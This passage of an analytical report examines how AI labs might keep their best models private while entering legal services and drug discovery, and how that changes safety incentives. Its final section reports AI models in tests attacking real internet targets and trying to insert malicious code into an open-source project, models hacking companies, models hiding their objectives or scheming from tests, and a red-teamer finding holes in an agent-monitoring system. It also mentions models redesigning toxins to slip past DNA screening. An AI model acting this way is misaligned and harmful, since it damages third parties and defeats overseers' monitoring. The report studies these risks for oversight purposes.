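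A lab can also favor its own consultants without withholding any model, by telling them what its next models will be able to do. OpenAI wrote that the Deployment Company's engineers would build for where its models "are headed", which suggests that they will know more about unreleased models than outside consultants do. An engineer who knows that the next model will handle long documents reliably can skip a workaround that a competitor spends three months building.

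### Claude's legal tools and the February sell-off

Legal work was easier for labs to enter because lawyers spend much of their time reading and writing documents. At the end of January 2026 Anthropic released a legal plugin for Claude Cowork, its assistant for office work. The plugin gave Claude instructions for reviewing contracts, sorting non-disclosure agreements and checking compliance.

On February 3 shares in Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, fell by about 16%. Shares in RELX, which owns the competing database LexisNexis, fell by about 14%. The main news for investors was that Anthropic was willing to sell directly to lawyers, and they may have expected it to go much further. The plugin revealed little about what AI could do, since it consisted largely of written instructions for a model that was already on sale. We can't tell from the share prices whether any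 lawyers cancelled their subscriptions.

Thomson Reuters later worked with the labs. LawSites' *Two Legal Research Providers Launch MCP Integrations with Claude* (2026) reported that by May the company was connecting its legal product, CoCounsel, to Claude. That month Anthropic launched Claude for Legal, with 12 plugins for different practice areas and more than 20 connectors that let Claude use law firms' existing databases and document systems. Above the Law's *Ironclad Founder Jason Boehmig Joins OpenAI* called the legal industry a battleground for OpenAI and Anthropic.

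*Introducing artifacts for legal work with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes ready-made tools that Anthropic added in October. One compares a legal document with its sources and flags quotations that don't match. Another compares contracts with a company's standard terms and sends unusual clauses to whoever approves exceptions. By then, Anthropic had added over 60 legal connectors, including one to Legora, a legal software company that competes with Anthropic.

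### Astra for Law and Copilot for Legal

Less than a month after Claude for Legal came out, OpenAI hired Jason Boehmig, a co-founder of the contract software company Ironclad, to lead its legal business. Líder Legal quotes him as saying it would be a mistake to think one company could do it alone, "even a frontier lab."

OpenAI launched Astra for Law on September 17. It uses the same GPT-6 Astra model released two weeks earlier, with added instructions for legal analysis and a searchable index of US cases, statutes and regulations covering more than 230 million web addresses. *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research* (Riley, 2026) reports that it passed 54% of 200 legal research questions from the testing company Vals AI, compared with 38.7% for GPT-6 Astra with ordinary web search.

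The improvement of about 15 points came entirely from the index and instructions, and competitors can build much of that themselves. The case law comes from CourtListener, a free collection run by the nonprofit Free Law Project. CourtListener also connects to Claude, and in August Free Law Project announced in *The Power of CourtListener Now Integrates With Google Cloud's Gemini Enterprise* (2026) that Google's legal product could use it too. OpenAI compared its product only with the same model without the index and instructions, so the score doesn't show how far OpenAI is ahead of specialist legal software, which has its own search tools.

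Much of the knowledge that lawyers charge for isn't in a public database, so OpenAI has also placed engineers in law firms. At Sullivan & Cromwell, they built a tool that reviews a new agreement using the firm's negotiating rules and past deals, then proposes changes. Those past deals are a complementary asset that OpenAI can't get from a free collection. The Deployment Company sells much the same service to banks.

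Microsoft's advantage is that lawyers already work in Word. Copilot for Legal, launched on October 15, offers more than 20 legal skills and makes its edits as ordinary tracked changes. In *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal*, Ambrogi (2026) writes that Microsoft is the fourth big AI company to enter law in five months, after Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. He finds that all four products follow essentially the same pattern.

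An early version of Microsoft's tool had more than 1,800 users, who generated nearly 100,000 edits in six months and kept about seven in ten of them. The average was about two edits per user a week, so most users were probably just trying it out. Microsoft published no results on an independent legal test. Still, it could sell the product to its Copilot customers worldwide on the first day, while Astra for Law was open only to selected firms. If customers care more about convenience than a few points on a test, a lab gains little in law by having a slightly better model.

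### Harvey and Legora

Harvey and Legora sell law firms AI software built on models they buy from the labs. Harvey owes its start to restricted access, since its founders, a lawyer and an AI researcher, could use GPT-4 months before the public. The London law firm Allen & Overy let them experiment in its offices and then gave the product to 3,500 lawyers, according to *Harvey's strategic evolution*, from Harvard Law School's Center on the Legal Profession. OpenAI's startup fund also invested in Harvey.

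By spring 2026 Harvey was worth $11 billion, but some people dismissed it as an expensive wrapper around ChatGPT and saw no reason to pay for it if the model inside could already do the work. In their Harvard essay, Anthea Roberts and David Wilkins take this objection seriously and write that they don't know whether specialist legal software can survive. But Roberts and Wilkins, who had not tried Harvey themselves, argue that its early work on security, including keeping each client's files separate, made it a safe choice for cautious law firms.

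Legal IT Insider's *OpenAI launches legal vertical with hire of Ironclad co-founder* points out that many legal software companies built their products on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before those labs moved toward serving lawyers directly. OpenAI had a good opportunity to weaken such companies, if it wanted to, when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September. It was two weeks from launching its own legal product, and Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described the model as OpenAI's new flagship.

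OpenAI gave Harvey and Legora access to GPT-6 Astra although they compete with it in legal services. It released the model to a limited group of organizations on September 3 and promised it to API developers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). By September 7, both Harvey and Legora had described their own tests of the model, and OpenAI had published Legora's results as advertising. Both companies therefore had the model at least ten days before OpenAI announced Astra for Law. This is good evidence against the simple theory that a lab entering an industry will keep its best public model from competitors there. The evidence doesn't cover OpenAI's unreleased models, some of which were stronger.

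Legora's tests also suggest that OpenAI would have gained little by withholding GPT-6 Astra, because Legora would have lost very little besides better checking of accounts. Artificial Lawyer reports that Legora had the model check draft accounts against their supporting records across 41 documents. The model found all four errors that Legora had planted and performed nearly 40% better than the previous model. Across all of Legora's test tasks, though, the average improvement was only about 3%.

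OpenAI was slower to share Astra for Law itself. At launch, it planned an API version but gave no date or price. *Introducing Astra for Law* (OpenAI, 2026) named Harvey and Legora among the customers who would be able to build on that version. Law firms could use OpenAI's legal index and instructions before its competitors could. A delay of a few weeks could easily have a technical cause, but that would be much harder to believe if Harvey still lacked the API version a year after law firms got the product.

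Both companies have some protection. Harvey has offered models from several labs since 2025, so it could replace OpenAI's if they became too expensive or arrived late. Microsoft also includes both companies' plugins in Copilot for Legal. The same firm can therefore be a lab's customer, its competitor, and a supplier of tools that make the lab's product more useful to lawyers.

### What the rules for lawyers allow

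A lab that wanted all the profit from legal work would open a law firm. Most US states don't allow this. They bar unlicensed people and companies from practising law, and only lawyers can own a law firm or share in its fees. Arizona dropped its ban on outside owners in 2021, and England and Wales have allowed them for longer. In 2025 the English regulator authorized Garfield, a firm that uses AI to help businesses recover small debts. A lab could open a firm like this in a few places, but it couldn't easily expand across the United States.

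In most states, the ban on sharing fees also prevents a lab from taking a percentage of a law firm's fee, as it might take a royalty on a drug. This limit would usually be a reason to keep the model and do the work in-house, but the same rules prevent the lab from doing legal work. That leaves the lab selling software, which favors releasing the model.

These rules matter less in companies' own legal departments. A manufacturer can use software to review its own contracts without anyone having to own a law firm or split a fee. Many of the tools in Claude for Legal suit these departments, including one that takes in legal requests from the rest of the company. If a lab takes work away from law firms, it will probably start by helping the firms' clients do more of their own legal work.

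Lawyers must also keep clients' information confidential. In 2024 the American Bar Association advised them to get a client's informed consent before entering it into an AI tool that learns from what its users type. OpenAI lets eligible law firms use Astra for Law through the API with no data retention. It is working with the law firm Latham & Watkins on how to maintain ethical walls, which stop lawyers on one case from seeing files from another. A lab that promises to keep no data learns much less from lawyers' use of its model, so serving law firms improves its models less than serving programmers does.

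Conversations with a chatbot have less legal protection when people use it without a lawyer. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York ruled that attorney-client privilege did not cover a criminal defendant's conversations with Claude, which he had started on his own. Anyone with a serious legal problem therefore has a reason to go through a lawyer, which makes lawyers more attractive customers for labs.

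The lawyer who signs a document is normally responsible for any mistakes AI made in it. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Software can catch invented cases by looking them up. Free Law Project warns that AI also produces arguments that subtly hurt the client, and only someone who understands the case is likely to notice them. In its October announcement, Anthropic leaves the final judgment to a lawyer, which is sensible and also keeps most of the liability away from Anthropic.

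A lab with its own law firm would have to pay for such mistakes. Suppose it charges $500 to review a contract, spends $50 on each review, and pays $1 million in damages for a missed clause. One missed clause in every 2,222 contracts would wipe out its profit. If the lab sells the model to a law firm instead, it earns less on each contract, but the firm and its insurer normally bear the loss. A lab might therefore sell a model long before it was willing to sell legal work done with it.

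### How to tell whether a lab keeps the best for itself

Law is a good place to look for commercial withholding because safety gives labs little reason to restrict legal models. A model that finds software flaws or designs proteins can help criminals, so a lab has a good reason to restrict it whether or not doing so is profitable. A model that is only better at reading contracts is much less dangerous, so safety would be a poor explanation if OpenAI reserved one for its own legal product.

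Besanson proposes an audit that compares a lab's own product with its API. For legal products, a fair audit has to give both sides the same index and instructions, because Astra for Law did far better than plain GPT-6 Astra with the same model inside. If a gap still lasted for months, it would suggest that the lab's own product was using a better model or more computing time. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists API limits that rise with a customer's spending, so they don't obviously penalize competitors, but published limits can't show how well the model performs for each customer.

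Clients of Ode and the Deployment Company could also notice, because the systems that engineers build run inside the client's business, and its technical staff can usually see which model those systems call. It would be strong evidence if that model wasn't available to anyone else and the lab had refused other consultancies that asked for it. A head start of a week or two would be weak evidence unless it happened with every release.

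A lab's use of a private model would be hardest to detect if its engineers had the model write a client's software, then connected the finished system to a publicly available model. The client would notice only that the engineers worked unusually fast. Outsiders would probably learn of it only from the lab's staff or its risk reports, such as the one in which Anthropic disclosed that employees used Model 2 for coding. That disclosure did not link Model 2 to Ode.

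## Biotechnology

An AI lab can use its best model to design a drug, patent the drug and sell it worldwide without letting anyone else use the model. Most US states bar AI labs from owning law firms, but no similar rule stops them from owning drugs. This makes drug discovery one of the more tempting fields in which to keep a model private. But drug trials take so long that a lead of a few months is worth much less than in software.

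### Patents and secrecy

A drug patent lets its owner stop anyone else from making or selling the molecule for 20 years from the date of filing. Companies usually file before human trials begin, so half of that time can pass before the first sale. US law can restore up to five years of the lost time.

A molecule has to be new to be patentable. In Europe, almost any public disclosure before filing rules out a patent, even a talk by the inventor. The United States gives inventors a year to file after they disclose, but a company that wants to sell worldwide can't rely on that. Drug researchers therefore keep a promising molecule secret until they file, and often until patent offices publish the application 18 months later. A software company has less reason for secrecy because it can release a rough version, learn from its users and fix the problems the following week.

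The model that designed a drug can stay secret even after the drug is on sale. A patent has to explain how to make and use the molecule, but not how the inventors thought of it. By selling the drug instead of access to the model, a lab avoids giving customers the outputs they would need to train a similar model through distillation.

Owning a drug can also pay far better than selling the tools used to find it. Schrödinger sells chemistry software to most of the big drug companies and earned about $159 million from it in 2023. It received almost as much that year from a minority stake in Nimbus Therapeutics, after the drug company Takeda bought a single Nimbus drug for $4 billion up front. Most drug programs fail, so such a good outcome is unusual, but a lab that runs many programs needs only a few like it.

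Better AI could make patents easier to get around. In *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), the US Supreme Court ruled that Amgen couldn't claim a whole class of antibodies by their function without showing others how to make all of them. A competitor with a good design model can therefore read a published patent and design a different molecule for the same target. This gives a lab with its own drugs another reason not to sell the model.

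Under US patent law, inventors must be human. A molecule that a model designed without guidance from scientists might be hard to patent, so a lab with its own drug programs has a reason to keep its scientists closely involved.

### What a short lead is worth in drug development

Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, thinks new AI models could cut drug development from twelve years to seven or eight, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs to tackle diseases*. He also thinks better safety predictions could double the success rate from 8% to 16%.

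His figures help show how little a head start is worth on its own. Suppose a successful drug earns $1 billion a year from approval until its patent expires, 20 years after filing, and the company discounts future profits by 10% a year. With twelve years of development and an 8% chance of success, the program is worth about $143 million at filing, before development costs. Getting the drug approved three months sooner adds only about $6 million. Doubling the chance of success adds $143 million, and so does cutting development to seven and a half years.

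A lab with a better model therefore gains much more from choosing better molecules than from choosing them sooner. If its rivals get an equally good model three months later, they can choose better molecules too, but they will rarely choose the same ones. In 2014 US regulators approved Merck's Keytruda and Bristol Myers Squibb's Opdivo, two cancer drugs that block the same protein, less than four months apart, and both went on to sell extremely well.

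A lab could try to get more from a short lead by filing patents on hundreds of molecules before its rivals caught up. But patents on barely tested molecules are easier to challenge, and the lab would still have to pay for trials or find partners who would. Trials also require recruiting patients and waiting to see how they respond. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) acknowledges that much of the work of speeding up drug development involves policy and operational bottlenecks more than scientific ability.

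### AlphaFold and Isomorphic Labs

Google DeepMind shared less of its protein models as they became more useful for designing drugs. It published the code for AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, in July 2021. It also worked with a European research institute to build a free database of predicted structures, which held more than 200 million a year later.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, founded the drug-design company Isomorphic Labs within Google's parent company, Alphabet, in 2021. In May 2024, DeepMind and Isomorphic published AlphaFold 3 in the journal Nature. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) explains that the model could predict how proteins interact with DNA, RNA and small molecules, so researchers could see how a candidate drug might attach to its target.

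DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 without its code, which it had released for AlphaFold 2. Scientists could use the new model only through a free website that limited daily use, prohibited commercial use, and accepted too few small molecules for them to try out new drug candidates. More than 1,000 people signed an open letter complaining that researchers couldn't properly check the work or build on it.

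DeepMind restricted access at least partly for commercial reasons. Pushmeet Kohli, its head of AI for science, told Nature that DeepMind had to balance scientists' access against Isomorphic's ability to pursue drug discovery. DeepMind had also consulted more than 50 experts, including some on biosecurity, but a fear of bioweapons wouldn't explain why it barred commercial use in particular.

Days after the protest began, DeepMind promised to release the code within six months, and did so that November. Academics could apply for the model's parameters, but companies still couldn't use them. By then the Chinese company Baidu and the startup Chai Discovery had built similar models, largely from the published paper. The same month, MIT researchers released Boltz-1, which companies could use freely. The restriction protected Isomorphic's advantage for only about six months, probably because the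 paper explained the method so well.

Isomorphic revealed much less about its next system, the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE). On February 10, 2026, it released a 27-page technical report on what the system could do. The company described the results as a preview of "a subset of IsoDDE's capabilities". Scientific American reported that the company was keeping the model to itself and that developers of open-source tools had to guess how to match it.

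IsoDDE estimates where a molecule will bind to its target and how tightly, which helps chemists decide which molecules to make. It can also find unknown docking sites on a protein within seconds. Isomorphic claims to use it daily in its own drug programs, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI drug discovery spinoff Isomorphic Labs claims major leap beyond AlphaFold*.

Drug companies can hire Isomorphic to use its models on their targets. It signed its first such deals, with Eli Lilly and Novartis, in January 2024. Dubach (2026) put the upfront cash payments from its partners at $82.5 million, about a fiftieth of the deals' total potential value. The rest depends on results, so Isomorphic's position is closer to owning part of each drug than to selling software.

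Investors have funded this approach. Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced on November 17 that it had raised $5 billion in a round led by Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital. Andreessen Horowitz joined the round, and Alphabet invested again. The company had also raised $600 million in March 2025 and $2.1 billion in May 2026, bringing the total to $7.7 billion. *Milestone Monday* (Eluri, 2026) reported that it signed a research deal with Merck on November 19.

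In January 2025 Hassabis hoped to have AI-designed drugs in trials by the end of the year, but Isomorphic still had no drug in human trials in mid-November 2026. It had reported positive preclinical results in cancer and immunology, from its own programs and its partners'. The investment therefore reflects what investors expect from a private model, and no one will know for years whether they were right.

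### From selling tools to developing drugs

Anthropic began by selling to drug companies. In October 2025 it launched Claude for Life Sciences, a version of its assistant that connects to scientific tools. Its head of biology, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, wanted "a meaningful percentage" of the world's life sciences work to run on Claude, according to *Anthropic launches Claude for Life Sciences to speed up drug discovery* (Çelebi, 2025).

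In April 2026 Anthropic bought Coefficient Bio for just over $400 million in stock. OncoDaily's *Anthropic’s $400M Bold Bet on Coefficient Bio Signals a Critical Shift* reports that Nathan Frey and Samuel Stanton, who had worked on computational drug discovery at Genentech, founded the startup in September 2025. Coefficient can't have had much of a drug pipeline after seven months, so Anthropic was probably paying mainly for people who knew how to build one.

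*Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists* (2026) describes an app Anthropic launched on June 30 that combines databases, programming tools and rented computing power. At the launch event, Anthropic also said it would start its own drug programs for diseases that drug companies consider unprofitable. The Decoder reports that Anthropic chose to do so because the work fitted its mission and because doing it firsthand would help the company build better models and tools for the industry.

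The following month Anthropic bought Mithril Medicine, a company with one employee. Long's *Anthropic Goes All In on AI Drugmaking*, an article for Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest account. Mithril's founder, Cody Tranbarger, was working on two rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy. He used Claude to manage contracts, shipping and experiments with 11 outside laboratories. In less than 18 months he took one treatment from an idea to tests in mice, with encouraging early results. He now works at Anthropic, which expects human trials to begin no earlier than late 2028.

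Tranbarger got Mithril that far as an ordinary customer. He hired laboratories instead of building one, so early drug discovery may need fewer complementary assets than it used to. But Anthropic has since set up a biology laboratory, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026).

Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (October 27, 2026) described these programs alongside work with six partners: BigHat Biosciences, Bristol Myers Squibb, Divergence Labs, Enveda, Generate Biomedicines and The Column Group. At Divergence Labs, Claude designed about 35,000 antibodies for food allergies in roughly a month, almost without supervision. Early screening found 20 that could pull the allergy-triggering antibody off immune cells, including three that did so better than the standard drug.

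Some of the more immediately valuable results involved paperwork. Long reports that Enveda tested Claude on 1,061 pages of manufacturing documents. Claude found all 11 problems that human reviewers had found and seven that they had missed, and the time people spent on review fell from over 25 hours to under three. Claude also drafted a regulatory document in four hours, which normally takes about three months. A lab can charge for this kind of work now because the savings don't depend on a drug succeeding, while any profit from Mithril's treatments is years away.

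Anthropic announced all this a day after filing to sell shares. *AI Labs Are No Longer Just Selling Tools To Drug Developers* (Ellis-Taitt, 2026) notes that the filing put the potential to discover cures first among AI's benefits. CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease and generate big bucks* presents drug discovery as part of Anthropic's plan to make a profit for its new shareholders. Anthropic's choice of neglected diseases suggests a charitable motive, but rare diseases can also be lucrative. In 2023, for example, Sarepta launched a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy at $3.2 million a patient.

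OpenAI is also moving into biotechnology. Ellis-Taitt reports that the company has bought a platform for coordinating drug programs, and that Edward Kliphuis of the investment firm Sofinnova expects a frontier lab to buy an entire pharmaceutical company in 2027.

### Claude's protein designs

In August 2026 Anthropic published the results of an experiment in which Claude designed minibinders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target. Claude chose where on each target to attach, ran specialized open-source models to generate candidates, and picked 30 designs per target. Staff gave it a long initial prompt but no further scientific guidance. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins.

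Claude succeeded against 14 of the 15 targets, and 354 of its 1,320 designs bound to their target. Opus 4.8 had a hit rate of 22.6% and Mythos Preview 26.7% when each worked on all its targets in one 48-hour session. Mythos Preview reached 35.1% when it worked on one target at a time. Anthropic gives 10–15% as typical for the field. Claude's hit rate ranged from 0% to 90% across targets.

Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that computing for the single-target runs cost up to $10,000 per target. At a 35% hit rate, that is under $1,000 for each protein that bound, excluding laboratory work and the cost of running Claude. If binders are this cheap, having one is no longer much of an advantage. Anthropic points out that minibinders aren't a standard kind of drug, and that finding a strong binder is only the first step towards a drug.

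Anthropic also released its prompts, designs and test data. Publishing makes it much harder for anyone to patent those proteins later, but Anthropic probably gave up little of commercial value because most of the targets were standard benchmarks. The following month it released faster versions of more than 30 open-source biology models, which competitors can use without paying Anthropic. An internal Claude model, which Anthropic did not release, had sped them up about fourfold on average. Releasing the faster versions is good evidence that Anthropic does not keep everything useful in biology to itself, although cheaper design tools also make Claude, which operates them, more attractive to buy.

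### Why labs restrict biology

The skills that help design medicines can also help design weapons. Researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported in 2022 that they had taken a model built to steer drug designers away from toxic molecules and rewarded it for toxicity instead. In under six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including known nerve agents. Microsoft researchers reported in 2025 that AI could redesign known protein toxins so that the software DNA suppliers use to screen orders often missed them. They worked with suppliers to close most of the gap before publishing.

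Neither experiment produced a weapon, and making one would take laboratory skills that few people have. But a capable AI assistant can explain techniques, fix failed experiments and run specialized software for someone who couldn't do these things alone. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. In *Anthropic report*, a physician's account of the cases, Gounder (2026) points out that Anthropic blocked the work though no law required it to.

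A lab can't recall a biological method after giving it to the wrong person. Developing a vaccine takes months at best, while a software company can patch a flaw within days. This is a strong reason to restrict the most dangerous work, even if the restrictions inconvenience many honest scientists.

### The conflict of interest

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked most biology questions for the public but not for its own scientists. It announced its own drug programs three weeks later. Anthropic was therefore developing drugs while deciding how much help other drug developers could get from its best model.

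Anthropic eased the limits in stages. On August 7 it cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% but still barred work such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Professional researchers gained less than an 85% cut would imply. On August 18 Anthropic wrote that the public still could not use Fable 5 for protein design or other research with potentially dangerous uses. In *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026), it offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted Claude subscriptions, but Fable still blocked professional drug development work.

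By late October, Anthropic had opened its Life Sciences Verification Program, which lets trusted institutions use its strongest models with looser safeguards. Since November, organizations in biomedical research have also been able to apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had promised some researchers in June that they would get fuller access within weeks, but ten weeks later it was still calling the program one of its highest priorities. The difficulty of vetting biologists could easily explain the delay, though Anthropic's own drug teams didn't have to wait.

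They probably gained very little from this head start. Even if a rival's program fell three months behind, the earlier example suggests that three months adds only 4–5% to the value of a drug. Opus 4.8, which answered the questions Fable blocked, did nearly as well as Mythos Preview in the comparable protein test. It also found binders for TNFα, an important target in inflammation, which Mythos Preview failed to do. Blocking biology questions also cost Anthropic sales to an industry it badly wants as a customer. Profit from its own drugs therefore seems a poor explanation for the original limits.

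The small gap between the models also weakens the safety case for restricting protein design in Fable 5 alone. If Opus 4.8 could do much of the same work, blocking it in Fable 5 did little to stop a determined customer. But Anthropic may reasonably have worried about skills the binder test didn't measure, such as planning and solving problems in the laboratory, which a stronger model would also bring to a dangerous project.

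The conflict will become more serious if Anthropic starts working on common diseases or if its restricted models get much better than its public ones. Drug companies that already hesitate to give labs their data, as The Information has reported, would then have another reason to distrust them.

### How a lab could show that its limits are neutral

A lab would be most convincing if it gave up its head start by keeping its drug teams off a restricted model until outside researchers can apply for it. It could at least publish the date when each group got access. If its own teams regularly had a model six months before any outside drug company, the lab would need to explain what made those companies more dangerous than its own teams.

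An AI lab that restricts access to its strongest models should apply the same checks to its own biologists as to outside biologists. Its employees could also misuse a virus, so the lab should log and review any dangerous work they do.

Vetted researchers should get access without having to sign a partnership, share their data or give the lab a stake in what they discover. Anthropic could publish how many organizations apply to its verification program, how many it rejects and how long they wait, with separate figures for companies whose drugs would compete with its own. An outside body could review the rejections, since applicants often can't make their research public. Anthropic was working with the US government on its access program in August, which would help if officials had a say in who gets access.

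Muscular dystrophy would be a good test of whether Anthropic's commercial interests decide who gets access. Gene therapies for it typically use a modified virus to carry a gene into muscle, so a company developing one might trigger the virology block with legitimate work. That company would also be competing with Anthropic's own program. If Anthropic approved it as quickly as a cancer startup doing similarly risky work, it would be hard to argue that commercial interests were behind the decisions.

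## How holding back and entering industries change safety incentives

A lab that keeps its best model private, or earns its money in other industries, has different incentives to prevent accidents than a lab that sells access to everyone. Some make it more careful, but keeping a model private leaves fewer people to notice problems, and revenue from other industries can make it more expensive to stop when someone finds one.

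### Misuse and missed faults

Holding back a model keeps criminals from using it. A delay like the five months that Project Glasswing gave defenders could help even more in biology. The protection lasts until another lab catches up or a thief copies the model's parameters, and theft is more tempting when nobody can buy access to the model.

Selling a model, on the other hand, gives a lab a strong reason to build safeguards. Anthropic built Fable 5's safeguards because it wanted to sell the model to outside customers, and it would have had much less reason to build them for a model that only its own staff used. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that labs often do research with "helpful-only" versions of their models, which comply with any request.

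Outside users also find faults that staff miss. Suppose a fault appears once in ten million conversations. If a lab's staff have 250,000 conversations a day with the model, they will run into it about once every 40 days. If the public has 500 million conversations a day, the fault will appear about 50 times a day. Even if only one person in 100 reports it, the lab will hear about it about once every two days.

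But the fault also affects those 50 people a day. That is acceptable if the model misquotes a contract, but not if it explains how to make a virus. The case for withholding is therefore strongest for faults that could do great harm the first time they appear, and weak for the ordinary errors that make up most complaints.

A lab can get some of the same criticism by inviting a few outsiders to test its systems. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of David Rein, a METR employee who spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. He found several new vulnerabilities. The UK's AISI and its American counterpart have found ways around Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards, which the labs then strengthened.

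Invited critics can also challenge a lab's reasoning. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that its models automating research posed very little risk of catastrophe. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

Labs can stop inviting outside testers, however. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that AISI would not get to test the two labs' newest models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. AISI had caught an Anthropic model attacking real targets that July, so the timing looks bad, but we can't infer the labs' reasons from it.

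### Power in a few hands

Withholding also leaves decisions about a powerful model to the few people who run the lab. Kwon and Casper point out that a lab's private use of its models determines what the public gets later, and when, because those models help build the next ones. Nobody outside the lab can examine these choices. An employee with the right permissions could also redirect an internal system towards harmful goals, either deliberately or by writing careless instructions.

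The best argument for holding back the strongest models is that a government can supervise three companies much more easily than everyone who can download a model, but this is true only if the government knows what models they have.

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic elects most of its directors. A company set up by the seven founders gets 50.1% of the votes on other shareholder matters. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if employees agree. He considers the trust a good governance body but doubts that it is an AI safety body.

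The trust can also ask outsiders to review Anthropic's risk reports. It had not done so for the August 2026 report, and Mowshowitz thought it should next time.

### Risks inside the lab

Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe," and that the company's responsibility starts in training and includes how it uses its own models.

Labs give internal models permissions that no customer gets. According to Kwon and Casper, these include access to the lab's private code, the ability to start training runs, and connections to other AI systems. If such a model had goals its makers didn't want, it could distort safety research or corrupt the training data of its successors.

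Anthropic similarly warned investors in its S-1 filing that Claude does a growing share of the company's research, including safety research, and that misaligned behavior could undermine that research, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Anthropic's models have also become better at concealing their objectives, and its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result."

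Anthropic rated four dangers in its August 2026 risk report. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's account, gives these ratings:

| Danger | Rating | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned models in high-stakes settings | Low | Raised from "very low" |
| Automated research and development | Low | Less confidence than before |
| New kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Low | Substantial uncertainty remains |
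| Known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | No higher than low | Raised after Anthropic found a gap in its safeguards |

Anthropic raised the first rating mainly because of AISI's tests in late July. AISI had turned off the usual safeguards and deliberately given the models internet access. In ten of 122 attempts at one challenge, a model acted against real targets on the internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, including an attempt to slip malicious code into an open-source project. Anthropic thought its formal argument probably still supported "very low" but raised the rating as a precaution.

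This was a government test, so it isn't direct evidence of what happens inside Anthropic. But internal models often have fewer safeguards and more access than models sold to customers, so the test conditions were less artificial than they may seem.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that biology filters were missing from May 2025 to April 2026 for contractors who help train Claude. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. Still, it had taken eleven months to notice that contractors lacked a safeguard it applied to customers.

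Anthropic's own tests have also harmed outsiders, and keeping a model off the market does not prevent this. A letter from members of Congress, published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), concerned three incidents in which Anthropic's models hacked companies without Anthropic knowing. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic discovered the incidents only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review 141,006 past test runs. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar complained that Anthropic had not fully answered whether there were other incidents.

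The August report's case for "low" starts from a simple sum. It divides misalignment into the kinds Anthropic knows about, unknown kinds that would show up almost everywhere, and unknown kinds that appear only in certain situations. The total risk is

$$R=\sum_i p_i\,h_i\,u_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of each kind, $h_i$ is the harm it would do, and $u_i$ is the share of that harm that Anthropic's precautions would fail to prevent.

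Mowshowitz accepts the calculation but doubts that anyone can estimate the numbers in it. Anthropic relies heavily on the claim that its models are bad at scheming without revealing it in their written reasoning. The evidence for this comes largely from tests, and a model that was good at hiding its scheming might hide it in tests too. Anthropic concedes that if this claim is wrong, many of its other claims fail.

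Suppose a lab puts the probability of a dangerous kind of misalignment at 1% and expects monitoring to miss 10% of the harm. The expected harm is then 0.1% of the possible harm. If the model can hide its intentions, the lab's tests have led it to underestimate the probability, and monitoring also misses more harm than the lab expects. With a probability of 5% and monitoring that misses 80% of the harm, the expected harm is 4% of the possible harm, or 40 times as much.

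Internal use has advantages, because the lab knows who is using the model, can record everything it does, and can switch it off without breaking a customer's software. Mowshowitz agrees that an internal trial is valuable if the company monitors it properly. These are good reasons to use a model internally before selling it, but weaker reasons to keep it internal permanently, because staff will probably give it more permissions as they come to depend on it.

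According to Axios, Anthropic was less confident than before about the risk from automated research because its most concrete tests no longer showed improvements. A lab that can't measure how much better a model has become will struggle to decide which permissions to give it.

### What customers pay a lab to prevent

Customers in other industries are often more demanding than people who chat with a model at home. A bank wants a record of every decision, and a hospital wants to know how often the model gets a dose wrong. If a lab sells finished work, it may also have to pay for mistakes, as it would if it owned a law firm. These demands and the liability give the lab good reasons to spend money on testing.

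Some of that testing also helps prevent much worse accidents. A model that secretly uses a customer's computers for its own tasks costs the customer money and shows an early sign that it might escape control. A lab that stops this behavior for commercial reasons will also learn something about how models might escape control.

Customers pay mainly to avoid harm to themselves. If a hospital chooses the safer of two labs at a higher price, it pays the whole difference, while everyone in the world shares the benefit of a slightly lower risk of catastrophe. Even a hospital that cares about that risk has little reason to pay to reduce it through its software contract. Regulators also focus on the product. A drug regulator checks whether a drug works and is safe, and has no reason to ask whether the model that designed it could also design a virus.

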